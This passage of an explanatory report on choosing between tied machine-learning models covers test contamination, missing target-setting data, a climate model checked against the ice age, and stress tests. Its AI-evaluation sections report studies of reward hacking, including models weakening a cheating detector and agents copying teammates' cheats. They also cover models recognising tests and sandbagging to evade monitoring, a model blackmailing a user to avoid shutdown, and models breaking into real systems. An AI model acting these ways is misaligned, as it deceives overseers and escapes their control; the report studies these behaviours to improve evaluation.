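| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE, which had the highest average, falls to last place after the correction. The correction underestimates a model that could have solved some of the reproduced questions anyway, and overestimates one that learned from questions it did not reproduce. But a developer choosing a base model by the original averages could not have known how much of ERNIE's lead came from memorization.

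*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much exposure to test answers raises accuracy in a controlled experiment. Each of 2,048 new programming tasks had four possible answers, and nobody could work out the right one from the task alone. Singh trained one copy of a model on the answers to half of the tasks and another copy on the answers to the other half, then compared the two copies on the same tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and type of task. When Singh reworded the tasks, the gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points. These figures may not apply to ordinary tests, because the models were trained on each answer 64 times and could not have found it by reasoning.

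Rewording also helps test questions get past the filters that developers use to remove them from training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3. They found examples with the same content in different words for all the problems in MBPP, a programming test, and for 76 per cent of those in another, CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of these examples. The data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of ZebraLogic, a test on which Olmo's developers had reported results. The developers have since corrected this.

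Training on reworded copies of test questions can help a model answer questions it has never seen. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. It did not rise on a related test, but Olmo's score there was close to guessing, so this is weak evidence that the gain was confined to MuSR. When copies made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, roughly the rate the researchers estimated for real training data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Withholding some of a test's questions is therefore not enough if the training data contain others like them.

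### Private, new and altered tests

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting its scores on a popular set of 500 programming tasks from public projects. For some tasks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or details of the task description. In one case, GPT-5.2 recalled a setting from a project's release notes that the hidden tests required but the task did not mention. Testers can respond to this problem by writing new questions or keeping them private.

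OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found contamination rarer and less severe. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model scoring 80.3 per cent must have passed at least 75 broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution.

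OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, such as its own GDPval, but says that they take a lot of resources. A private test stays private only if the tester runs the model on their own computers, since using a company's online service means sending it the questions. Singh mentions two public tests, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, that keep adding recent material so that testers can use questions written after a model's training data were collected. A later date rules out exact copies, but a new programming problem may still need the same solution as an old one.

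A question can be new to a model and still be in-distribution. A freshly written school arithmetic problem resembles many others on the web, so it measures how well a model handles familiar problems, and good models may tie on it. Altering a familiar task can reveal more, because a model that relies on remembering the original solution will then get it wrong. MaxxBench does this with 89 programming tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8 per cent on the original tasks and 62.5 on the altered ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 83.8 and 68.0. Both scores may have dropped partly because the altered tasks are harder. Kimi's lead also shrank from 8.0 to 5.5 points, so the original tasks may have exaggerated the difference between the two models.

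## When no data from the relevant setting exist yet

Testers can alter a programming task and have data from a new setting the same day. But the data needed to choose between candidate models are often harder to get. They may be expensive, they may depend on events that haven't happened yet, or collecting them may mean allowing the accident that the developer wants to prevent.

### Three reasons why the data are missing

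A hospital may hold thousands of suitable scans that only a specialist can label. Every method that uses labels from the target setting still works, but the developer has to manage with few labels. At $50 a scan, labelling the ten disagreements that were enough in the earlier example would cost $500. Finding ten disagreements by labelling familiar scans at random would cost $500,000.

Other data come only with time, such as next winter's patients or the later course of an epidemic. If the decision can wait, the developer can run several tied candidates side by side and choose when the outcomes arrive. At a clinic with 20 new patients a day, two models that disagree on a quarter of them produce ten disagreements in two days. But if the models predict whether patients will survive for five years, the labels take five years to arrive. Until then, the clinic can act on the predictions that all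 the candidates share and refer the other patients to a doctor. This doesn't protect against mistakes that all the candidates make, since even fifty classifiers will all label a cow on a beach as a camel if they all rely on the background.

In the third case, collecting the data requires the dangerous event to happen. For example, nobody can observe how a control system handles a real reactor accident until one occurs. If a model fails with probability p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent when n reaches about 3/p. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 times therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, all from the relevant setting. If even one failure is intolerable, the developer has to rely on substitute data or restrict the model so that people can survive and correct its first mistakes. With restrictions,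 the developer can learn from real use, but only about the restricted model.

A test can also accidentally become the dangerous event. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which models from the company's Claude family broke into other organizations' computer systems during security exercises. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given Claude access. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, including one from the fourth incident, which occurred in January 2026. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

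### Substitutes and what they assume

The most common substitute for future data is a backtest, in which the developer treats an earlier date as the present. To choose a model for use two years from now, the developer trains the candidates on data up to 2022, tests them on data from 2024, and repeats this with other starting dates. This assumes that the next change will resemble past ones. As with hospitals, the number of periods matters more than the number of examples. Ten years of records contain only nine year-to-year changes, and perhaps none includes a new type of scanner or a pandemic.

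A single backtest cannot show whether an improvement will be as large on later data. In the FMoW satellite image dataset, the test images come from later years than the validation images. Irie and colleagues found that training with smaller batches helped in both periods, but choosing checkpoints by their performance in their worst region helped much less in the later one.

Simulation can produce test data for situations that have never occurred. A developer could render cows on beaches, or put a driving system on a virtual road with a child running across it. The simulator has to be right about whatever distinguishes the candidate models, and it can't supply facts its makers didn't know. An epidemic simulator needs the infectious period as an input, so running it can't reveal that period.

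Simulated situations can also exaggerate a problem. In May 2025, Anthropic researchers gave language models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept closing off the model's other options until it occurred. That July, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute criticized many such tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Researchers who build these tests reply that extreme cases help identify real dangers. A developer could use such a scenario to learn whether two candidates differ, but not how often the difference would matter in ordinary use.

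Editing real inputs requires less invention than creating them from scratch. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the times of blood tests in hospital records, and Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of bird pictures with plain grey. The tester must know the right answer for the edited input and must change only the intended feature. This method tests only for shortcuts that someone already suspects.

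To choose a model from such results, the developer needs a rough idea of how common inputs like the edited ones will be. Suppose model f is right on 95 per cent of ordinary inputs and 40 per cent of edited ones, while g is right on 90 per cent of both. If a share s of future inputs resembles the edited ones, f's accuracy will be 95 − 55s per cent, which is below g's when s exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The developer therefore only needs to judge whether s will be above or below that threshold.

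### Judging a climate model by the ice age

When the future lies outside the range of recent experience, another extreme period may be a better guide than the recent past. For example, climate scientists used the last ice age to judge CESM2, the second version of the Community Earth System Model.

A climate model's equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming it predicts after carbon dioxide in the air doubles. According to the science magazine Eos, models have traditionally given values between 1.5 and 4.5°C, but many of the latest exceed 5°C. CESM2 is one of these, with a sensitivity of 5.3°C in a standard 150-year simulation. It reproduces the size of twentieth-century warming well and matches many modern observations better than its predecessor did.

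The historical record may fail to settle the sensitivity because industry emitted two things at once. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, while the tiny particles called aerosols cool it, partly by making clouds more reflective. A model that exaggerates both effects can still get the total right. A rough calculation shows how. Suppose greenhouse gases have added 3 watts of heating per square metre, and a doubling of carbon dioxide adds 3.9. CESM2's clouds respond to aerosols with 1.7 watts of cooling. A later version of the model has a sensitivity of 3.9°C and only 1.3 watts of cooling. If we ignore other influences, the eventual warming is

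5.3 × (3 − 1.7)/3.9 = 1.8°C for CESM2, and

3.9 × (3 − 1.3)/3.9 = 1.7°C for the later version.

The two nearly tie. But if the greenhouse heating doubles to 6 watts and the aerosols stay the same, they give 5.8 and 4.7°C.

At the coldest point of the ice age, about 21,000 years ago, the air held only 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide. *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model* (Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues, 2021) found that the climate model CESM2 made the ice age more than 11°C colder than the preindustrial climate. The simulations used the same aerosol emissions for both climates, so aerosols could not offset the effect of an excessive sensitivity. Estimates from natural records of past sea temperatures put the real cooling at about 5.6°C (95 per cent range 4.4 to 6.8°C). Zhu and colleagues concluded that CESM2's high sensitivity is incompatible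 with this evidence and that the model probably predicts too much future warming. According to the CESM project page, the excess comes from an unrealistically strong cloud feedback, meaning that changes in the clouds amplify a change in temperature too much.

Modellers then looked for the faulty part of CESM2 by replacing pieces of it with older versions. They used a coarser grid and stopped after 100 simulated years, so the standard model cooled less than in the original test. They also estimated sensitivity with a simpler ocean model, which gave higher values for CESM2.

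| Version of the model | Ice-age cooling (°C) | Climate sensitivity (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CESM2 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Whole atmosphere from the previous version | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Older treatment of how cloud ice forms | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Older treatment of droplets and ice particles | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Older treatment of turbulence | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Limit on ice particles removed, shorter time steps | 6.4 | 4.0 |

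The last row shows the model with a fault corrected. The programmers had kept a limit on the number of ice particles in a cloud after changing the part of the model that the limit was written for. Removing the limit and calculating cloud processes every 75 seconds instead of every 600 brought the cooling close to the evidence. Tuning the corrected model produced the version with a sensitivity of 3.9°C, which still reproduces the historical warming of about 1.1°C.

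The ice age was therefore good evidence against the standard model, but it left four of the versions in the table tied. All four fall within the range from 4.4 to 6.8°C, and their sensitivities run from 3.7 to 4.3°C. The modellers preferred the corrected version because its treatment of clouds has a better basis in physics and agrees better with some satellite observations. It does slightly worse than the standard model on other measures, such as how much sunlight clouds reflect.

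The test itself is also open to doubt because the modellers left out changes in vegetation, which would have added more than 1°C of cooling, and the extra dust of the ice age. A longer run of the tuned version cooled by 6.7°C, and the modellers estimate that it would eventually reach about 7.3°C, just outside the range. Because they had adjusted the model to fit the ice age, they could no longer use the ice age as held-out data.

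The choice also assumes that the processes that amplify cooling amplify warming too. Among the versions the modellers tried, those with a colder ice age did have a higher sensitivity (correlation −0.93). But they are all variants of one model, so they could share an error that comparing them would not reveal. Better support comes from two warm periods, about 50 million and 3 million years ago, for which the standard CESM2 also gave temperatures that were too extreme.

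### AI systems in new roles

Developers of general-purpose AI systems often lack data for two of these reasons at once. They expect to give future models longer tasks, more access and less supervision than any model has had, so the data don't exist yet. Collecting the data could also cause a disaster if a model misused its access. Developers therefore have to judge models from tests in more familiar conditions, and recent experiments show how much such tests can miss.

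In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. They gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real programming exercises from Anthropic's own training, and it learned to cheat. The behaviour spread to other tasks. In one test, models that had learned to cheat tried to weaken a cheating detector 12 per cent of the time. The researchers then applied ordinary safety training based on chat-like conversations. After that, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved as an agent, when it took a series of actions with software tools. A developer who compared it with a harmless model by chatting with both could have found them tied. Using more varied situations in the safety training was one of the remedies that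 worked.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, compared agents working alone with agents working in teams. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but they could report the fault. When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, the rate was 94 per cent among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4 per cent among those that saw only honest work.

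The comparison between models matters most for model selection. Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, with 78 agents in each condition. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |

With no accepted cheat in view, gpt-4.1 looks slightly better than gpt-5.6-terra, but the difference is only 1.5 standard errors and could be due to chance. With one accepted cheat in view, gpt-4.1 is worse by 28 points, or about four standard errors. A developer who needed agents for teamwork and tested them only without an accepted cheat in view would have had no good reason to prefer gpt-5.6-terra and might have picked gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases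 with an accepted cheat in view.

The effect may arise partly because agents learn how to cheat from the record. Seeing a working cheat with no author or label raised cheating among single agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. But approval also had a separate effect. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Even without a teammate's cheat, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading in their instructions that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

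Other changes to the setting produced very different results. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5, so how companies' models rank may depend on the details of the experiment. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

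Neither study needed data from the future, since researchers could have run agentic tests or shown agents a teammate's work at any time, at modest cost. These failures are evidence that testers overlook relevant settings, and that they can often sample a setting safely once somebody thinks of it.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Using a substitute means assuming that the model will treat it like the real setting. A language model may be able to tell the difference, since tests often contain invented companies, suspiciously convenient evidence or tasks that nobody would set. If the model behaves differently in tests, the features that mark a test play the same role as the grass that an image classifier uses to recognise cows. They predict which behaviour earns a good result, but they are absent in the target setting.

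Suppose a model misbehaves in a share b of real situations of some kind. It recognises a share r of the tests, behaves well in all of those, and behaves as it really would in the rest. The tester then observes misbehaviour in a share

(1 − r)b

of tests. A model with b = 1 per cent and r = 20 per cent misbehaves in 0.8 per cent of tests. One with b = 5 per cent and r = 95 per cent misbehaves in only 0.25 per cent, so the tester picks the model that is five times worse in use. If both models recognise every test, they tie at zero whatever b is, and adding tests of the same kind doesn't help.

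Passing every test is also weaker evidence if the model recognises some of the tests. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 tests without a failure would normally show that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. If the model recognised 90 per cent of them, only 300 were informative, and those show only that the rate is below 1 per cent.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models distinguish tests from real use. They gave models transcripts of both and scored each model by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores don't show how often models make this distinction unprompted. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked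 on being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. That figure omits any cases where the model recognised the test without mentioning it.

By 2026, Anthropic was treating models' ability to recognise tests as a limit on its own evidence. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that the company found models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. Anthropic thinks they may do so more consistently than researchers believe, and it acknowledges that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. It also considers whether a model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, for instance to reduce the monitoring it faces. METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was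 over test recognition, which it thought might weaken the company's assessment of how the model would behave.

More realistic tests lower r, but they could also teach a model that realistic surroundings are probably simulated. Such a model might take less care when its surroundings are real. In the four security incidents, the models had been told they were in a simulation but were acting on real systems.

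### Whether earlier evidence can count

Some writers think that no test before the decisive moment can be enough. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) gives four reasons. An AI system might behave well only where people can check it, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong did while hiding his doping. It might behave well only while people have power over it, as King Lear's daughters did before he gave up his kingdom. Present systems may lack the abilities that would make later ones dangerous, so testing them is like testing a treatment for a human condition on mice. And systems far more capable than people might act in ways nobody can anticipate. The King Lear problem belongs to the third case, since the only conclusive test is to give up power over the system. The mice problem belongs to the second case.

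Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers can test an AI system only while it is too weak to kill everyone, but their methods must still work once it is strong enough. If the methods fail then, nobody will be left to learn from the failure. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that training might be so chaotic that running it twice would produce systems with different preferences, which would be an extreme form of underspecification.

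In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees that developers will have to succeed on the first critical try, but says they can learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. The disagreement is then about how closely the earlier failures resemble the later ones.

One argument that the tied models will behave similarly in the new setting is that training produces less varied models than the size of the near-optimal set suggests. In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticize the inference that a trained model will probably have bad goals because most models that fit the training data do. They point out that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should merely memorize their examples, because most functions that fit the examples give wrong answers on new ones. In practice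 networks do well on new examples, so training does not pick from the set at random.

This is a good reply to the counting argument, but training can be regular and still favour the wrong model. On Teney and colleagues' collages, ordinary training reliably produced models that used a few pixels of the handwritten digit. Such regularity would help developers use earlier models to predict failures, but retraining with new seeds wouldn't remove those failures.

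People who expect regularity also cite two results that don't show that separately trained networks behave alike on unfamiliar data. Draxler and colleagues found that continuous paths of low loss connect such networks, but that loss is measured on familiar data, so the models along the paths are tied models in this report's sense. Moschella and colleagues found that separately trained networks arrange the same inputs in similar ways internally. However, DivDis can train two heads that share all of a single network's internal features to give different answers on target inputs.

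Results from target settings where models have been tested are stronger evidence, but they are mixed. In-distribution accuracy predicted accuracy on newly collected ImageNet photographs almost perfectly, but it predicted accuracy at Camelyon17's test hospital poorly. Changing the random seed barely affected small image classifiers on familiar data, but it greatly changed BERT's performance on some unfamiliar sentences. Nobody yet has a general rule for telling in advance when deep learning will behave regularly.

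A second argument is that deployment is gradual. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last and receives only slightly more freedom, then experience with one model is a backtest for the next. Anthropic reasons this way. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which contains that assessment, rated the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe as very low but not fully negligible. Karnofsky is one of the report's four authors, so a person can believe that safety is hard to measure without thinking that present evidence is worthless.

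Gradual deployment is most informative about failures that are frequent and small. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations will show up quickly in a system that holds many millions, provided that somebody notices it. But gradual deployment can't reveal a fault that depends on an opportunity no model has yet had. Developers also need enough time between steps to learn from each one. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. If new models arrive twice as often, developers have half as long to observe each one before the next one replaces it.

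### How far the evidence reaches for current models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies this kind of evidence to the company's newest models. One of its central claims is that these models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. The company bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad models, the details of how it trained the current ones, and the results of its alignment tests. The experience with earlier models is a backtest, and the experiments resemble the use of another extreme regime. The alignment tests depend on the models not recognising them as tests.

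Anthropic lists ways these substitutes could fail. Models might have hidden abilities, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, they might recognise tests more often than the company believes, and some might misbehave only in circumstances that are hard to find. The company has also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

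In October, METR researchers reviewed this part of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk as of July was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples Anthropic withheld from the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

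Developers can avoid much of the difficulty with unsampled settings by arguing that a model's abilities are limited. If it can't carry out a catastrophic plan, they don't need to predict whether it would try. But the argument requires sound tests of ability, which sandbagging could undermine, and it stops holding as models improve. The same blogger notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to measure further progress. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

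## Stating what the model must do

Data from the relevant setting can break a tie only if someone can say which answers are right. Everyone agrees that the cow on the beach is a cow, but some other inputs have no correct label until someone states what the model is for.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that each combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. Four image classifiers trained on ImageNet labelled the same pictures. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, while the classifiers did so 17 to 43 per cent of the time. All four classifiers had correctly labelled the original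 objects and textures, so tests on those pictures could not have revealed the difference.

The instructions told people that "there is no right or wrong answer", so their answers were not an answer key. Suppose a developer has two tied classifiers, one relying on shape and the other on texture. A search for disagreements would quickly turn up the picture of a cat with elephant skin, but the person labeling it would need to know what the classifier is for. A toy shop that sorts its stock by animal needs the answer "cat", while a customs office looking for goods made of elephant hide needs "elephant". Given the same pictures, the shop would choose the shape classifier and the office would choose the texture classifier, and more pictures of this kind would not change that.

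Another requirement sometimes settles the choice. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the objects. When shape and texture conflicted, this network classified by shape 81 per cent of the time. It also coped better than the ordinary network with almost every kind of distortion except blur. A developer whose cameras produce noisy pictures could therefore prefer it without deciding whether a cat with elephant skin should be classified as a cat or an elephant. However, the two networks were not tied, because the new one was 60 per cent accurate on ordinary pictures and the ordinary one was 76 per cent accurate.

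### Contracts and the tests that can refute them

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* uses the term "contract" for an explicit statement of how a model should behave that a test can prove false. The ordinary held-out test checks one contract, which concerns average accuracy on new data from the training distribution. Another contract is "Replacing the background never changes the answer", which a single picture can refute. A statement like "The classifier understands what a cow is" doesn't qualify, because nobody has said what result would refute it.

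D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three types of stress test. A stratified test divides the test data into groups and compares the model's performance across them, as they did by skin type for the system that identifies skin conditions. It can reveal that a model performs badly on one group despite a good average, but it can't explain the difference or find a group that nobody recorded. The size of the smallest group also limits the test's precision, and the smallest skin-type group had only 109 pictures.

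The wording of the contract can decide which model passes. Suppose model f is right on 85 per cent of pictures in one group and 72 per cent in another, while g is right on 74 and 70 per cent. If the contract limits the gap between groups to 5 points, only g passes, even though f is more accurate on both groups. If it instead requires at least 71 per cent accuracy in every group, only f passes.

A shifted test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a specific way. The tester can alter existing inputs, for instance by adding fog to photographs, or collect new ones with a different instrument, as with the retinal photographs from the fifth camera. Those photographs show how well each copy of the eye-disease system works with that camera, but not which property of the camera causes errors. A copy that passes may still fail with a sixth camera.

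A contrastive test uses matched inputs that differ in one respect and checks how the output changes. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to score how similar two sentences are in meaning. For each occupation they then calculated

similarity("a woman is walking", "a doctor is walking") − similarity("a man is walking", "a doctor is walking"),

putting the name of the occupation in place of "doctor". If a model does not associate the occupation with either sex, the difference should be zero. Between them, the copies' scores on the ordinary test ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, measured by correlation with human ratings. But the correlation between these differences and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

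To run this test, the tester needs to know only that the person's sex should not affect the score, not how similar a doctor and a woman really are. A model that gave every pair of sentences the same score would pass, so the tester must also check accuracy. The result applies only to the sentences in the template.

A contrastive test also assumes that the change should make no difference to the model's output. When the researchers shifted the times in hospital records, they treated the hour of a blood test as a sign of staff routine. They acknowledge that kidney function varies over the day, so a good model might have some reason to use the time of day. Relying on staff routine is also a fault only if the routine may change. The test measured how much each model relied on timing, but a hospital would have to decide how much reliance is too much.

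### Passing one test leaves other requirements open

A model that meets one contract may break another. The correlations mentioned earlier come from 100 language-inference models with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary tests, so differences in general quality could not produce agreement between the stress tests. The table gives some of the rank correlations. "Two genres" means that the researchers applied the same test to the kind of text used in training and to other kinds.

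| Stress tests compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes, two genres | 0.8 |
| Antonyms, two genres | 0.8 |
| Sentences of very different length, two genres | 0.3 |
| Negation and shared words | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Negation and spelling mistakes | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Antonyms and numerical reasoning | 0.0 to 0.1 |
| Antonyms and sentence length | −0.3 to 0.2 |

With 100 models, correlations between about −0.2 and 0.2 could be due to chance. The results for sentence length are hard to interpret because scores on even two versions of that test hardly agree. The test may be noisy, or the ability may depend on the genre. Scores on the antonym and spelling tests each agree well with scores on another version of the same test, but the correlations between the two abilities are only 0.0 to 0.2. For the image classifiers, too, no correlation between different kinds of corruption was clearly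 distinguishable from zero.

Suppose a developer has seven unrelated requirements and half of the candidate models meet each one. Only one candidate in 128 would meet all seven, so a developer with 100 candidates would have a 54 per cent chance of finding at least one that did. That model would still have only an even chance of meeting an eighth such requirement that nobody had tested.

D'Amour and colleagues favour building stress tests for each application over standardizing on particular benchmarks. A medical model may need to work in later years, for different patients or under different hospital routines, depending on where doctors will use it. They also point out that a stress-test result applies to only one trained model, so a developer who retrains with a new seed has to run the tests again.

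Buyers can still use shared benchmarks to compare models from different developers, which they can't do when each developer writes its own tests. A developer can also leave out tests that its model might fail. A hospital could avoid both problems by writing its own tests and running every supplier's model on them, but it would need the time and expertise to write them.

### Writing the tests with CheckList

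Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, offer a method called CheckList for writing such tests for language models. The tester draws up a grid. Each row is a capability the task may require, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and each column is a type of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. "I didn't love the food" should count as negative.
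- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the answer alone, such as replacing one place name with another in a complaint about an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the answer one way. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its sentiment more positive.

Testers can generate many examples from one template. A sentence pattern with ten ways of negating, ten positive verbs and twenty nouns gives 2,000. The tests that change an input need no labels, because the tester only compares the model's outputs before and after the change. A commercial sentiment classifier from Google failed 76 per cent of one set of negation examples. Changing place names altered its answer in 21 per cent of cases, and adding a negative phrase made its rating noticeably more positive in 35 per cent.

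Two of the models in the study, BERT and RoBERTa, were practically tied at deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, with accuracies of 91.1 and 91.3 per cent. The table shows each model's failure rate, in per cent, on some of the tests.

| What the model must recognise | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Life "before becoming" and "after becoming" an agent are different topics | 100.0 | 0.0 |
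| "Before 10pm" and "after 10pm" are different | 98.0 | 34.4 |
| "Is she an adviser?" and "Did she use to be one?" are different | 61.8 | 96.8 |
| Removing "not" changes the question | 18.6 | 0.0 |
| Replacing a word with a synonym does not | 22.8 | 39.2 |
| "Does Anna love Benjamin?" means "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | 65.8 | 98.6 |

Neither model is better on every test. The first three tests all concern time, yet RoBERTa does better on two and BERT on the third, so a developer who had run only one of them might have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others. A single test can also mislead about the cause of a failure. RoBERTa treated "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" as the same question every time, so it seems to have relied on the order of the names. Its result in the last row, taken alone, might suggest instead that it treats most reworded questions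 as different.

Ribeiro and colleagues report that practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those who didn't, and found almost three times as many faults. The team behind a commercial sentiment classifier also used it to find new faults in a model they had already tested extensively. This is good evidence that the grid helps people think of tests, but not that they think of all the important ones. Ribeiro and colleagues describe their list of capabilities as a starting point, to which users should add whatever their task requires. The failure rates are also weak evidence of how often a model fails in ordinary use. BERT's 100 per cent failure rate in the first row, for example, does no harm if nobody asks such questions.

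### Requirements written in prose

A general-purpose assistant might have to write a poem, discuss a medical symptom and edit a computer program, so its developers write many of its requirements in prose. OpenAI's Model Spec contains requirements of this kind. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI turned its Model Spec into tests, identifying 225 clauses and checking them with 596 short conversations. In one, a developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku whatever happens, and a user asks for three. The model should write one, because the developer's instruction takes priority. Another model grades each reply, using the Model Spec and a short note on what counts as compliance in that conversation. Guo and Wolfe say the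 Spec should be sufficient in theory, but the notes make the grading more accurate. A clause that seems clear in general may not settle how to grade a particular case.

Compliance ranged from 72 per cent for the older GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, with the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87 per cent. With 596 conversations, the 2-point difference between the last two could easily be luck. Guo and Wolfe warn that the totals do not reflect how important or common each situation is. Each clause has only two or three conversations, so a model that broke a clause a fifth of the time would have at least a 51 per cent chance of passing every conversation for that clause. The conversations cover only simple, everyday requests in text.

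Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for situations that such a document doesn't settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests in which an assistant would have to trade one value against the other. The models also wrote versions in which the user clearly favours one of the two values. In one example, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve costs.

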